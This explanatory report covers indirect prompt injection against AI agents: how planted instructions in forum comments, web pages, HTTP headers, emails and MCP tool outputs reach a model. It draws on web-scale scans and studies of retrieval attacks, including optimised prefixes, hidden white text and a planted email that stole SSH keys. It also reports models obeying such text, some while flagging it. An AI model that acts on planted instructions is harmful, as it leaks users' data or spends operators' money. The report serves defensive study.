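# How injected instructions reach AI agents through search engines, business software and MCP servers

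## What is an injected instruction, and who controls each step it passes through?

Indirect prompt injection is an attack on software built around a language model. Someone with no authority over the software plants text, called an injected instruction, in content that the model will later read, such as a web page, an email or a support ticket. The model may then act on it. In a jailbreak, by contrast, the user is the attacker and the request itself is harmful. *PIPETTE* (2026) points out that a model can defeat a jailbreak simply by refusing. In an indirect injection, the user makes an ordinary request, and the hostile text is mixed in with material that the model has to read to do the job.

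The attack matters most for agents, which are language models that can call tools and so act as well as answer. An agent's operator is the organisation that deploys it and chooses its tools and permissions. The model only produces text, so to use a tool it writes a tool call, a structured request that names the tool and gives its inputs. Ordinary software around the model carries out the request and adds the result to what the model reads next. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) counts reads as well as writes as tool invocations, which suits this subject because hostile text gets in through reads. The damage comes from consequential actions, meaning tool calls that send data out, spend money or change something.

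A model's context is all the text it receives when it produces its next output. For an agent, this includes the operator's standing instructions, the user's request, descriptions of the available tools and the results of earlier tool calls. The surrounding software normally resends all of this at each step, so a hostile passage that enters at step three is still there at step four. *PIPETTE* includes this in its formal definition, in which one contaminated result contaminates every later context in the run.

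### A support agent and a forum comment

A hypothetical firm sells accounting software and runs an agent to answer support requests. The agent can search the web, read and update tickets in a system that another company hosts, look things up on a third party's documentation server, and send email.

A customer opens a ticket about an error message. The agent reads the ticket, searches the web for the error and finds a thread on a public forum about the product. An outsider has posted a comment there. Half of the comment is a plausible answer to the question, and the rest is an instruction for any AI system reading the page to email the customer's ticket history to an outside address. The outsider needed only a forum login to post it, and has no account with the firm and has never accessed its systems.

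The documentation server in this example is an MCP server, a program that offers tools and data to agents through the Model Context Protocol (MCP). The protocol is a shared standard, so developers don't have to write a custom connection for every tool. It has spread quickly. Surapani and colleagues cite a count of 177,436 agent tools that appeared in public MCP repositories between November 2024 and February 2026.

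The Model Context Protocol documentation defines three roles: host, client and server. The host is the application that runs the agent, keeps the conversation and enforces security policy. It runs a separate client for each server connection. Servers can run on the operator's own machines or on someone else's, and by design they should not see the whole conversation or see inside other servers.

Those rules protect the conversation from the servers but do little about text that the servers send into it. Felendler, Gandhi and colleagues (2026) observe in *From Tool Orchestration to Code Execution* that existing implementations put tool outputs straight into the context, along with each server's descriptions of its tools. Some newer designs have the model write a program that calls the tools in a separate environment, so that only the final result enters the context. Felendler and colleagues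 found that this uses far less text but still lets hostile content in, for instance through error messages that the model reads when its program fails.

### One stream of text

Why would a model take orders from a forum comment? Before the model processes anything, the software joins every piece of the context into a single sequence of tokens, which are words and fragments of words. Zhang, Huang and Gu (2026), in *Origin Is All You Need*, locate the weakness in attention, the calculation that sets how much each token bears on each other token. In simplified form, the score between tokens $i$ and $j$ is

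$$a_{ij} = \frac{h_i^{\top} h_j}{\sqrt{d}}$$

where $h_i$ and $h_j$ are lists of $d$ numbers that represent the two tokens as the model currently reads them. No term in the formula records whether a token came from the operator or from a stranger. Developers do put markers around the operator's instructions and the user's messages, but those markers are tokens too, and only training gives a model any tendency to respect them.

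Older systems had related flaws. Telephone networks carried control signals on the same line as the voice, so a caller who whistled the right tone could control the switch. Schneier on Security's *LLMs’ Data-Control Path Insecurity* (2024) recounts how the phone companies fixed this in the 1980s by moving the commands to a separate channel. Databases had SQL injection, in which text typed into a web form ran as a database command. Parameterised queries fixed this by guaranteeing that the database engine never interprets the user's input as an instruction.

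*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues that prompt injection may never have a fix equivalent to the one for SQL injection. A database engine treats commands and data differently, so engineers had a boundary to enforce, whereas a language model only predicts the next token from the text so far. The argument is strong for models as companies build them now, but weaker for all possible models, since Zhang and colleagues have built one that attaches an origin label to every token, and they report attack success rates near zero.

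David C prefers a different comparison, the confused deputy, which is a component that a less privileged party can trick into using its privileges. The outsider in the example cannot send mail from the firm's account or open its tickets, but the agent can, so the outsider's power is limited mainly by what the operator lets the agent do.

### The first demonstrations

Prompt injection got its name in September 2022, when researchers mostly pictured a user typing hostile text into a chatbot. In *Not what you've signed up for*, Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2023) introduced the indirect form and first demonstrated it on real applications. They attacked Microsoft's search chatbot Bing Chat, which ran on GPT-4, and the code-completion tool GitHub Copilot.

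In one Bing Chat test, the injected instruction told the chatbot to get the user's real name without raising suspicion. A researcher playing a journalist asked about the weather. The chatbot answered, then asked about the user's work, and later offered a link with the user's name encoded in it. The model chose its own persuasion techniques, since the instruction named none. Bing Chat ended the session if a user typed a jailbreak prompt but accepted such text from a web page. In a test on the researchers' own agent, an injected email spread itself when the agent read it, looked up the address book and forwarded it to the contacts.

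To avoid posting live attacks, Greshake and colleagues tested Bing Chat with text hidden in a local page, which they opened in the Edge browser beside Bing Chat's sidebar. The sidebar could read whatever page was on screen, so the tests skipped the steps in which a search engine indexes a page and selects it. The home-made agents could reach only prepared content, and the Copilot injections were much less effective inside larger programs. The work established that a model in a real product will act on instructions it finds in a page, but not how often an outsider's text reaches such a model.

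Attacks have grown more elaborate since. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (2026) sorts incidents by how many stages of a malware campaign they cover, and counts three in the Bing Chat demonstration. Of twelve incidents from 2024, five achieved persistence, meaning the compromise outlasted the session, and two covered five stages.

### The chain from author to action

An operator deciding what to trust needs to divide an attack by who handles the text, rather than by what the attacker achieves. The forum comment goes from its author to a hosting platform, which publishes it. A search company stores a copy in its index, and a retrieval service selects that copy for a particular query. A tool server returns the result to the operator's client, which is the software that runs the agent. The text then enters the context, the model reads it and writes a tool call, and the call has an effect in the outside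 world. An intermediary is any service between the author and the agent that the operator does not control, such as the forum company and the search company in this example.

An operator may see little of the text that a web search passes to its agent. With Anthropic's *Web search tool*, as it stood in November 2026, Anthropic's servers run the search and pass the results to the model. The operator gets the query, each page's address, title and date of last update, and up to 150 characters of any passage that the model cites. It also gets the page content, but encrypted so that it can't read it. To continue the conversation, the operator must store the encrypted content and return it unaltered, and Anthropic then decrypts it for the model.

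Microsoft's *Grounding agents with Bing Search tools* describes a service that likewise returns citations with web addresses. In July 2025 Microsoft told developers that neither they nor end users had access to the raw content from the search.

| Link | In the example | Who controls it | What the operator can see there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Author | Outsider with a forum login | The outsider | At most a username |
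| Hosting platform | The forum | The forum company | The public page as it looks now, which may differ from the copy in the index |
| Index or database | Stored copy of the thread | The search company | Nothing directly |
| Retrieval service | Search that picks pages for the query | The search company, or a model provider that runs the search | The query, page addresses and titles; from Anthropic, also the page content in encrypted form |
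| Tool server | The provider's search endpoint; for manuals, the third party's MCP server | Whoever runs the server | Request and reply, if the operator's client makes the call |
| Operator's client | The firm's support software | The operator | Everything that passes through it |
| Context | Instructions, ticket and search results in one sequence | The operator, apart from text that a provider inserts on its own servers | Whatever the client supplied |
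| Model | The language model | The model provider, unless the operator runs its own | The output, but not directly which passage caused it |
| Tool call | Request to send an email | The operator, through permissions | Tool, recipient and message body |
| Outside world | The recipient's mailbox | The recipient | A delivery record |

The operator's control begins at the sixth row, long after the outsider has finished, and does not include the model. With provider-run search, the operator loses control of the sixth row too, because the page text goes from the retrieval service into the context without passing through the operator's software in readable form. *SoK*, a survey of agent security by Shi, Du and colleagues (2025), recommends source labels where text enters, policy checks where the agent asks for permission, and secure logs at every transition. An operator can follow that advice only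 at the transitions it controls. At the others, it depends on the intermediary to label and log the text and share the results.

Not every attack passes through every step. *The Anatomy of a Prompt Injection* (2026) treats the delivery route as separate from the injected text. In the example, the outsider could put the same sentence in a support ticket, and no search engine would be involved. Blocking the forum would stop delivery through the forum, but the outsider could still send the same instruction by another route.

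### Three questions that "provenance" runs together

Provenance is the record of where a piece of text came from and what it passed through. It covers three separate questions: who delivered the text, who wrote it, and whether the writer has authority to instruct the agent.

The search provider delivered the forum comment, and the firm can be sure of that because it has a contract and a secure connection with the provider. The comment's writer is identified only by a username and has no authority over the firm's agent, however certain the firm is about who delivered the comment.

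By contrast, the customer writes the support ticket and the ticket company delivers it. The customer has some authority, enough to ask for help with their own account but not to have another customer's records sent anywhere. Authority has degrees and applies to particular actions. Authorship is less clear with the documentation server. If its owner copies user-contributed notes into the manual, the firm may know who delivered a page but not who wrote every paragraph on it.

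*What Guides the Agent?* (2026) turns the authority question into a rule. The method locates the instruction guiding the model's current decision, then looks up the authority level that the operator's policy gives to whoever supplied it. If that level is below the minimum that the action requires, the system flags the behaviour as malicious. This is the right comparison, but the method identifies the supplier from the structure and annotations of the context, which may identify only the deliverer. That is good enough for web results if the operator gives all of them low authority, but much less helpful for a ticket in which an employee's note and a customer's message both carry the label "ticket system".

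For a similar reason, Surapani and colleagues recommend keeping two separate maps. One shows how authority passes from the user to the operator, then to the agent and its tools. The other shows where content came from and where it can flow. A mailbox appears on both, because the agent needs authorisation to open it and any stranger can put text in it. The researchers also distinguish authentication, which establishes who is making a request, from authorisation, which determines whether that party may have what it asks for. The forum comment gets past a system that checks only authentication, because the email request does come from the firm's own agent.

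Even when an agent knows who wrote a text and trusts its facts, the writer may have no authority to instruct the agent. In *Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a product's provider could only write text attached to its own product. It could not change the product's public facts or see private information about the user. The provider's text told a GPT-5 assistant to promote the product, link it to whatever the assistant knew about the user, and offer follow-up help with it. Compared with neutral text, this raised the share of simulated users who chose the product in all 18 combinations of test environment and user model, with average gains of 33.7 to 77.4 percentage points depending on the environment. The size of the effect on real people is unknown. The researchers note that the provider's right to publish a product page does not include authority to direct the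 user's agent.

*From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes what influenced an agent's action from what supports it. A complete log might prove that the forum comment caused the agent to send the email, but that would not show that the comment gave the agent a good reason to send it.

### Multiplying along the chain

A planted comment does harm only if it gets through every step, so its chance of success is the product of its chances of getting through each one. The following fictional figures illustrate the method for one type of query, customers asking about the error message.

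- The search retrieves the outsider's page in 0.2 of queries.
- When it does, the injected instruction survives into the context in 0.7 of cases. In the rest, the retrieval service picks a different passage or a filter cuts the text.
- When the instruction is in the context, the model obeys it in 0.02 of cases and writes the tool call.
- When the model writes the call, the operator's permissions let it through in 0.5 of cases.

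The result is 0.2 × 0.7 × 0.02 × 0.5 = 0.0014, or 14 successes in 10,000 queries.

The first two figures multiply to 0.14, the exposure rate, which is the share of cases in which planted text reaches the model's context. Most laboratory tests instead measure the attack success rate, the share of attempts in which the agent does what the injected instruction says. These tests usually start with the hostile text already in the model's context. A test of that kind on the firm's agent, with its permissions in force, would give 0.02 × 0.5, or 1 percent. That is about seven times the rate for the outsider's forum post. Both rates are correct, but the test's rate covers only cases in which the text has already reached the model.

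Each figure is conditional on the ones before it, so the 0.02 must be measured in cases where the text reached the context, in the same form and at the same point in the run as in real use. In tests on 20 scenarios, *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents* (2026) found that the odds of success fell roughly threefold for each extra turn before the hostile text arrived. Suppose the 0.02 came from a test that delivered the text immediately, but the firm's agent consulted the manual before searching the web. If the same pattern held, 0.02 would drop to about 0.007 and the total to about 5 in 10,000, so the original estimate would have overstated the risk almost threefold.

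The product is also an average, and the successes may cluster. Customers who get the same error enter similar queries, so a page that ranks well for one of them probably ranks well for the rest. An operator could see no incidents for months and then several in one afternoon.

An attacker can raise the total by improving a single link. If the attacker rewrites the page to match the customers' wording and retrieval rises from 0.2 to 0.8, the total goes from 14 to 56 in 10,000, with no change in the model or the firm's settings. If the attacker instead finds wording that raises the model's chance of obeying from 0.02 to 0.2, with retrieval still at 0.2, the total rises to 140. Blunter wording may persuade the model more often but also trip more filters, which would lower the 0.7 chance of getting past them.

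The same calculation applies to the operator, who directly sets only the last figure. Cutting it from 0.5 to 0.05, for example by requiring a person to approve any email to an unfamiliar address, lowers the total to 1.4 in 10,000. But a fixed permission allows harmful uses along with legitimate ones. Shi and colleagues give the example of an agent with permission to read email, which can use it to summarise meeting notes or to extract password-reset links. Removing the agent's ability to send email would reduce the total to zero for this particular theft, but the injected instruction would still reach the model as often as before. The outsider could rewrite it to target whatever the agent can still do, including the answer it gives the customer.

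## How common are planted instructions, and who plants them?

The calculation for the support agent assumed that the outsider's comment was already on the forum, so it didn't cover how often anyone posts such a comment. Before 2026, the evidence on that was mostly scattered reports of individual cases. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues, April 2026) has the fullest count so far. It covers about half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. That half held 1.2 billion web addresses on 24.8 million hosts, a host being roughly one website.

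The researchers collected telltale phrases from earlier attacks and studies, such as commands to ignore previous instructions, and swapped in other verbs and nouns until they had 3,963 phrases to search for. The search produced 27,860 matches. Many were harmless, because a tutorial on prompt injection contains the same phrases as an attack. Two reviewers therefore grouped matches with the same wording and surroundings, checked the groups by hand, and then checked the remaining matches one at a time. They kept a match only if the text worked as an instruction to an AI system, and dropped quotations and explanations. The researchers accepted every match in HTTP headers, the technical fields that a server sends ahead of a page and that browsers don't display, reasoning that such phrases have no ordinary use there.

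That left 12,075 planted instructions on 285 hosts and 9,676 pages, or about one page in 124,000. The researchers added 3,312 more from Censys and Shodan, two search engines for internet-connected servers, for a total of 15,387. They searched those two only for the telltale phrases, so the total is useful for describing planted instructions but not for estimating how common they are.

Even the smaller figure should be read with care, because a few wordings and a few sites dominate it. In the full collection, 54 templates cover 95 percent of the instructions. The most common, an instruction to return random numbers, appears 3,504 times. Another, a request for a story, appears on 1,463 pages that belong to only two hosts.

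### Site owners, advertisers and commenters

Khodayari and colleagues sorted the Common Crawl instructions by who had introduced them.

| Who introduced the text | Instructions | Pages | Hosts |
|---|---|---|---|
| The site's own operator | 9,731 (80.6%) | 7,491 | 179 |
| Third parties whose content the site hosts, such as job postings | 2,124 (17.6%) | 2,058 | 25 |
| Users, in comments and the like | 220 (1.8%) | 127 | 81 |

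Site operators planted by far the most instructions, partly because one setting can put an instruction on every page they serve. More than half of their instructions were in headers. User comments make up 1.8 percent of the instructions but account for 28 percent of the affected hosts. The outsider in the support example belongs in the user comments row.

The host column is more useful to an operator deciding what to trust. On 106 of the 285 hosts (37 percent), someone other than the site's owner introduced the text, so trusting the owner does not tell the operator who wrote the instruction.

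Most of the writers don't seem to be trying to steal data. In the full collection, where one instruction can have several purposes, 8,894 instructions were meant to disrupt the AI system, nearly always by making it produce garbage. In 4,093, the writer objected to the reuse of personal or copyrighted material, and 3,096 were meant to expose bots, for example by telling any AI that fills in a form to include a particular word. While 1,521 promoted a product, a page or a person, only 13, on 10 hosts, were meant to extract secrets.

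The researchers classify disruption as offensive and content protection as defensive, but the two overlap. A site owner who tells visiting AI systems to output random numbers may well be trying to drive off companies that copy the site for training data. A support agent looking up an error message on the site can encounter the same instruction, so its operator has to deal with it whatever the motive.

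Businesses plant instructions too. Check Point Research's *AI Security Report 2026* (2026) reports that Microsoft found 50 cases, from 31 companies, of instructions hidden in "Summarize with AI" links. One click on a link stored a note in the assistant's memory telling it to treat the company as a trusted source.

Planted instructions seem to be far more common where writers expect a model to judge them. Walsh (2026), in *Prompt Injections Just Proved Something SEO Has Known For 25 Years*, cites a May 2026 study of 196,682 résumés, about 1 percent of which contained hidden injections. That is more than a thousand times the rate for web pages, although the two studies may not have counted the same things. Khodayari and colleagues found only 48 instructions promoting a job candidate, which is unsurprising because most applicants send their résumés to employers and never publish them.

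### What models did with the instructions

Khodayari and colleagues also tested whether models obey the collected instructions. They took 100 distinct instructions, each with a page that contained it, and asked 13 models to summarise the pages. Each model received every page in four formats, for a total of 5,200 runs, and the researchers checked each answer by hand.

| Format the model received | Model obeyed | Run failed |
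|---|---|---|
| Plain text, with the markup removed | 3.9% | 0.7% |
| Snapshot of the page as a browser renders it | 1.1% | 3.5% |
| HTML source | 1.1% | 20.3% |
| Raw server response, including headers | 0.2% | 25.8% |

Small models (up to 8 billion parameters) reading plain text followed planted instructions most often, in 8 percent of runs. The other groups of models, one of which included GPT-5.4, did so in 2.4 to 3.4 percent of plain-text runs.

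The researchers explain that markup shows when a passage is in a comment or styled as white text on a white background. Once software has stripped the page to plain text, the same passage looks like any other sentence. The low rates for HTML source and raw responses exaggerate the benefit of markup, because many of those runs failed when the page was too long for the model, and a failed run counts as one in which the model did not obey. The snapshot is a fairer comparison because few of its runs failed. Models given the snapshot still obeyed less than a third as often as with plain text.

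This matters for search and page-fetching services, for which plain text is attractive because it is short. Converting a page to plain text normally discards headers and HTML comments, so instructions planted there never reach the model, which lowers the exposure rate. But a hidden passage in the body of the page survives without the styling that marked it as hidden, and the model becomes more likely to obey it. The 3.9 percent may understate this increase, because if the conversion removed some of the 100 instructions, the rate for the rest was higher.

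The operator can't undo the flattening, because the styling is gone before the text arrives. An operator that buys search from a model provider and receives the page content encrypted can't check which format the model read. The service could render each page before flattening it and mark any text a visitor would not see. About 87 percent of the collected instructions were invisible to visitors, and Khodayari and colleagues suggest treating invisibility as a warning sign. Legitimate pages also hide text, such as collapsed menus and labels for screen readers, so marking hidden text would do less damage than deleting it.

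The trials are a limited guide to how agents would behave, because the models had one task and no tools. A model that answers in German because of an instruction on a page has obeyed it but done nothing consequential. The researchers did not measure whether an instruction that changed a summary would also change a later tool call. In six runs the model pointed out the planted instruction and followed it anyway, so an operator can't treat a warning in the output as proof that the attack failed.

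### Is the number rising?

Google published its own scan of Common Crawl in April 2026, covering monthly snapshots of 2 to 3 billion pages. Google first searched for pages containing well-known injection phrases, then used its Gemini model to assess the intent of each suspicious passage and whether it fitted the rest of the document. Finally, people reviewed what was left.

Google's results resemble those of Khodayari and colleagues. Google found pranks, such as an invisible request to change the assistant's tone, and guidance from authors who wanted AI summaries of their pages to include some context. Businesses asked assistants to recommend them over competitors, and at least one of these instructions seemed to come from an automated marketing tool. Some sites told AI systems to stay away, and one tried to lure them to a page that never finishes loading. The malicious instructions included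 a small number of attempts to steal data, as well as attempts to delete files on the user's machine. Most looked like experiments or pranks by individual site owners. Google saw no significant use of the data-theft techniques that security researchers published in 2025.

The malicious category grew by 32 percent between November 2025 and February 2026. Google gave no absolute numbers, so the rise could be from 100 pages to 132 or from 10,000 to 13,200, and three months is too short to establish a trend. Khodayari and colleagues took pages that had a planted instruction in October 2025 and looked up earlier copies. Of the pages with a copy from a year before, 66 percent already had a planted instruction. These data can't show whether planted instructions are becoming more common, because they leave out pages whose owners had removed an instruction by October 2025.

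Both scans also miss sites that require a login or forbid crawling, including most social media, because Common Crawl skips them. Google said it had observed injections on social media and promised a separate study, which it had apparently not published by early December 2026.

*Prompt injection in HTTP headers* (Andrews, 2026) describes a later scan by the security company Signals Corps, which covered only the headers of 217 million web responses. It found headers aimed at AI agents on 7,959 sites, including 30 injection attempts. Most of the other headers merely pointed to an MCP server or to llms.txt, a file of guidance for language models (Human Coders News, *Prompt injection via les en-têtes HTTP*, 2026). A companion scan of llms.txt files on 113,457 sites found two injection attempts.

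The 5,408 header instructions that Khodayari and colleagues found in Common Crawl came from at most 179 hosts, in a sample more than five times as large as the one in which the thirty were found. The two results may therefore be similar, and they don't show that planted instructions are becoming more or less common. Some of the thirty were harmless. IlSoftware.it's *Un sito può dare ordini nascosti agli agenti AI* describes one that demanded the answer "meow" and another from a research project that plants bait for agents.

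### What security companies see

The security company Forcepoint published its findings in the same week as Google. Sewani's *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild* analyses ten live pages that the company's systems had flagged using four trigger phrases. One page told agents to send $5,000 through PayPal, another steered them to a donation link, and a third contained a command to delete files.

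Forcepoint's ten examples show that such pages exist, but not how common they are, because Forcepoint did not say how many pages it had searched. Not every example is clearly criminal. One page contains a hidden paragraph with instructions for AI systems to credit the site's author and include the word "cows". Sewani classes another as an attempt to steal an API key (a password for software), but the text also mentions a "flag", the usual name for the prize in a hacking exercise, so the page may be a puzzle.

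Sewani thinks templates shared across several sites point to organised tooling. According to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* (2026), neither Forcepoint nor Google found sophisticated, coordinated campaigns. Copying would explain the shared wording just as well, since any site owner can paste in a line seen elsewhere, such as the random-number instruction that Khodayari and colleagues found on 373 hosts.

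Check Point, another security company, makes products that inspect prompts on their way to AI systems, so its figures come closer to an exposure rate than a count of web pages can. According to Check Point Research, the detection rate for long malicious prompts rose about fivefold between March and May 2026, to nearly 1 percent, while the rate for short ones stayed roughly level. The company interprets the rise as a sign of indirect injection, since an agent's prompts often contain whole web pages and documents.

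Length is a weak proxy for indirect injection, though, because a user can paste in a long jailbreak, and a long document that merely discusses prompt injection may set off a detector. The report describes the rise only as consistent with indirect injection becoming an operational threat. Check Point's promotional page, *The data and trends shaping the 2026 AI threat landscape*, goes further, claiming in a headline that indirect prompt injections rose fivefold in three months. The report also cites the totals from Khodayari and colleagues and from Forcepoint, so it does not independently confirm either.

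### What the counts leave out

The web scans that looked for known phrases all miss instructions in unusual wording. Khodayari and colleagues call their figure a lower bound for this reason, and say their search could overlook disguised text, languages other than English and instructions inside images. A site can also show the planted text only to AI agents and serve Common Crawl a page without it.

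The researchers searched for phrases that tell a model to drop its current task, which affected the kinds of instructions they found as well as the total. In the collection, 99 percent of the instructions tell the model to do this, but that figure doesn't show that attackers rarely use subtler persuasion. For example, a seller could discreetly include a request for an assistant to favour one product on a page without using any of those phrases, and the search would have missed it.

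Adding more phrases would catch more attacks, but also more articles about attacks. The reviewers rejected 57 percent of the 27,860 Common Crawl matches. Google also found that most hits from a simple search were educational material. Sewani points out that telling attacks from articles requires context, such as whether the page hides the text and whether it addresses an AI system directly or quotes an example. An operator that blocks every page containing a trigger phrase would therefore also block much of the writing on how to defend its agent.

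None of the web scans covers the support firm's other sources. Khodayari and colleagues warn that public archives underrepresent content behind a login, where customer-support agents often work. An instruction that an outsider sends in a support ticket doesn't appear on the public web, so only the firm and the ticket company could count it.

The number of planted instructions doesn't show how many agents obeyed them. A web archive records what a page contained, but not which agents read it or what they did next. Evidence of obedience has to come from what happened after agents read the page, and it is scarce. In July 2026 the security company Zscaler reported a website containing instructions for agents to make a small cryptocurrency payment. SC Media's *Malicious websites trick AI agents into crypto payments, context poisoning* reports that the attacker's wallet had received some payments,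 but none for the amount the site requested.

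## How does a planted page get through a search engine?

The support-agent calculation used a made-up 0.2 chance that the search would return the outsider's page. Measured rates range from zero to nearly 100 percent. Much of the difference comes from how many good pages compete for the query and whether the outsider wrote the text to rank well.

### From the crawler to the context

A search engine collects and indexes pages before anyone types a query. Its crawler, a program that follows links and downloads pages, copies the forum thread, and the engine adds the copy to its index. When a query arrives, the engine scores the indexed pages and returns a short list. Each entry normally has an address, a title and a snippet, the few lines of text under the title. If the snippets don't answer the question, the assistant's software fetches some of the pages and converts them to plain text. In some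 products, a second model reads that text and writes a summary for the main model.

An AI search product may rewrite the user's question before searching. Chen, Hong and colleagues (2026) examined ten such products in *Unveiling the Resilience of LLM-Enhanced Search Engines against Black-Hat SEO Manipulation* and found that eight clearly do this. An attacker therefore has to make the planted page rank for a query that a model will write later.

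The security company Tenable worked out from the outside how ChatGPT searched the web in 2025. Its *HackedGPT* (2025) describes a process that Microsoft and OpenAI shared, although the researchers couldn't tell exactly how the two companies divided the indexing.

| Step | Who ran it in ChatGPT | What an outsider could influence |
|---|---|---|
| Crawling and indexing | Microsoft's Bing and OpenAI, each for part of the web | The page, and which version each crawler received |
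| Writing the query | ChatGPT | Nothing directly |
| Ranking and choosing snippets | OpenAI's search service, partly on Bing's index | The page's wording, title and description |
| Fetching the page and converting it to text | OpenAI | Whatever the page's server sent back |
| Summarising | SearchGPT, a second OpenAI model | The text SearchGPT read |
| Answering the user | ChatGPT | The summary, if SearchGPT followed the planted text |

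ChatGPT answered from the snippets alone when it could. An instruction deep in a forum thread would then enter the context only if the snippet happened to include it. Site owners can get an instruction into the snippet more easily, because search engines may take the snippet from a description that the owner writes. Sometimes an agent can get only the snippet. *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?* (Chen, Ren and colleagues, 2026) collected real search results for an experiment, and about 30 percent of them had no page text because of paywalls and blocks on automated reading.

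Where an instruction is hidden on a page can determine whether it survives the conversion to text. In a small test for *Hidden prompts in web content*, Saxton (2026) published one fake council page about bin collections with six instructions for AI assistants. The converter dropped the two in an HTML comment and an image's alternative text. It kept the other four, including white text on a white background, as ordinary sentences.

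An operator that builds its own agent usually buys search from a provider, and the products differ in how much of this process they include. According to Firecrawl's *Best Search Tools for AI Agents in 2026*, a vendor's guide, Brave returns structured results from its own index. Tavily extracts an answer and can also supply the raw page content. Perplexity's Sonar returns a finished answer with citations, so the operator gets only what another company's model wrote after reading the pages.

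### Ranking in an embedding search

Many agents search documents by embedding, a list of numbers that a model computes for a text so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The software computes an embedding for every document in advance. It then computes one for the query and returns the closest documents, usually by cosine similarity:

$$\mathrm{sim}(q,d)=\frac{E(q)^{\top}E(d)}{\lVert E(q)\rVert\,\lVert E(d)\rVert}$$

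Here $E(q)$ and $E(d)$ are the embeddings of the query and the document. If the search returns five documents, a planted text is returned only if it scores higher than the fifth-highest-scoring genuine one.

Chang, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier*, measured how often a search returns a planted text. They used 11 public collections from search research, ranging from 26,000 to 8.8 million documents. For each of 100 queries per collection, they added a single planted text and checked whether it appeared in the top five results. A plain injected instruction never reached the top five in any collection. An order to ignore all other sources has little in common with a question about mortgages or vaccines, so hundreds of legitimate documents score higher.

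The researchers then had a program try many short strings of words in front of the instruction and keep the ones that raised the similarity score. On seven of the collections, strings of five to ten tokens brought the planted text into the top five almost every time. On the two hardest, strings of around 15 tokens typically did so more than 80 percent of the time. Copying the user's query in front of the instruction worked much less well, succeeding about 20 percent of the time on one of those two.

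Newer and larger embedding models gave no protection. Chang and colleagues compared eight models, including paid services from OpenAI and Voyage AI, on a collection of financial questions. Strings built for each model worked nearly every time. Building a string with OpenAI's model cost about 21 cents per query.

The size of a document collection did not visibly affect whether the attack worked, but the quality of the competing documents did. The researchers measured that quality by the similarity score of the fifth-best legitimate document. In a medical collection that score averaged about 0.64, and the attack never failed. In a large collection of web passages it averaged 0.75 for the queries where the attack succeeded, and was as high as 0.82 where it failed. An unusual error message that only a few forum threads discuss is therefore a much better target than a common one with pages of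 good answers.

To test the whole chain, Chang and colleagues planted one email in an Enron employee's real correspondence and asked agents ten ordinary questions about the mailbox. In a team of agents running on GPT-4o, the best version of the attack stole SSH keys, which are used to log in to other computers, in about 80 percent of runs. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so this figure is a poor guide to what current models would do. The result also depended on the team arrangement, since a single agent on the same model ran the attacker's code in only 2 to 4 percent of runs. The researchers suspect that the agent that ran the code in the team trusted a teammate's request because it had seen neither the email nor the user's question.

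### Does this carry over to commercial web search?

Chang and colleagues tested searches that rank by embedding alone, not systems that combine embeddings with keyword matching or re-rank the first results with another model. Their attacker also needs to know, or guess well, which embedding model the target uses. A string built using a small Qwen model got the text retrieved only 10 percent of the time when the search used OpenAI's model, although strings built using OpenAI's model averaged 74 percent across the models tested.

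Some web search is similar to the systems tested. Exa's index, for example, runs on embeddings, according to Firecrawl. General search engines also weigh signals such as links and site reputation, and they reject a lot of spam before ranking. A mailbox has only its spam filter. The near-perfect retrieval rates therefore apply most directly to private collections that outsiders can write to, and only loosely to Bing or Google.

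Chen, Hong and colleagues have the best evidence on commercial AI search. They gathered 1,000 pages that had reached Google's top 50 results for some query through black-hat search engine optimisation, tricks that break a search engine's rules. They then ran each query three times on nine AI search products, including ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity. The products kept 99.78 percent of the pages out of their final references. Most of the blocking happened at retrieval, where the spam page failed to appear in 98.2 percent of the cases that reached that stage.

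This is encouraging, but the figure overstates how well the products resist spam. The researchers chose each page because it ranked on Google for one exact query, so a different engine or a reworded query would often miss it even without any defence against spam. When they sent the rewritten queries back to Google, 98 percent failed to find the original page. An honest page that barely made Google's top 50 might have been lost just as easily. ChatGPT also ran no search for three-quarters of the queries, mostly because it treated a bare keyword as a statement. The study tested old tricks aimed at ordinary search engines, not prompt injection, and used models such as GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5 that are now well out of date.

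In a second experiment, Chen, Hong and colleagues built 450 websites for invented products, using seven techniques designed for AI search. Splitting text into short segments and filling a page with guesses at the rewritten query were among the most effective. In several AI search products, pages with those guesses appeared at least twice as often as plain pages. The researchers told each search product to search only within their own domain, so the planted pages didn't compete with the rest of the web. The experiment can therefore compare the techniques, but it can't show how often any of them would succeed.

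Marketplace's *How easy is it to game AI search results?* (2026) reports one case in which a researcher invented a deodorant brand and got ChatGPT to recommend it over real ones.

### Borrowing a page that already ranks

The outsider in the support example commented on an existing forum thread, which is simpler than building a page. The thread ranks on its own merits in searches for the error message, so the comment gets the same ranking.

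Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026) studied this route in *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*. A deep-research agent answers a question by running many searches and writing a report with citations. The researchers found that the search results are often predictable, despite the unpredictable wording of the searches. Across 176 questions on 11 topics, pages that users can write on, such as Reddit threads and Wikipedia articles, made up 17 to 23 percent of what three open-source agents retrieved. A few of those pages came up repeatedly, and one agent retrieved the same YouTube video for all 11 questions in a group about comparing products.

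The researchers picked pages that recurred in this way and simulated adding as few as 13 words to promote an invented product or business. The agents retrieved the altered page in 57 to 76 percent of runs. When a search returned the altered snippet, the final report named the invented entity in 38 to 51 percent of cases. These retrieval rates are far above the fictional 0.2 in the support example, even though the attacker did not optimise anything for the search engine.

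To avoid polluting the live web, the researchers changed the search results before they reached the agent. The tests that gave the agent only snippets assumed that the search engine would pick the planted text for the snippet, which a real engine might not do. Other tests gave the agent full Reddit threads. The planted text made up at most 4 percent of each thread, but the reports still named the promoted entity in 30 to 53 percent of the cases where the search returned the thread. The researchers couldn't fully test OpenAI's and Google's deep-research products, because those run their searches on the companies' own servers, though about 12 percent of the citations in Google's product pointed to pages where users can add text.

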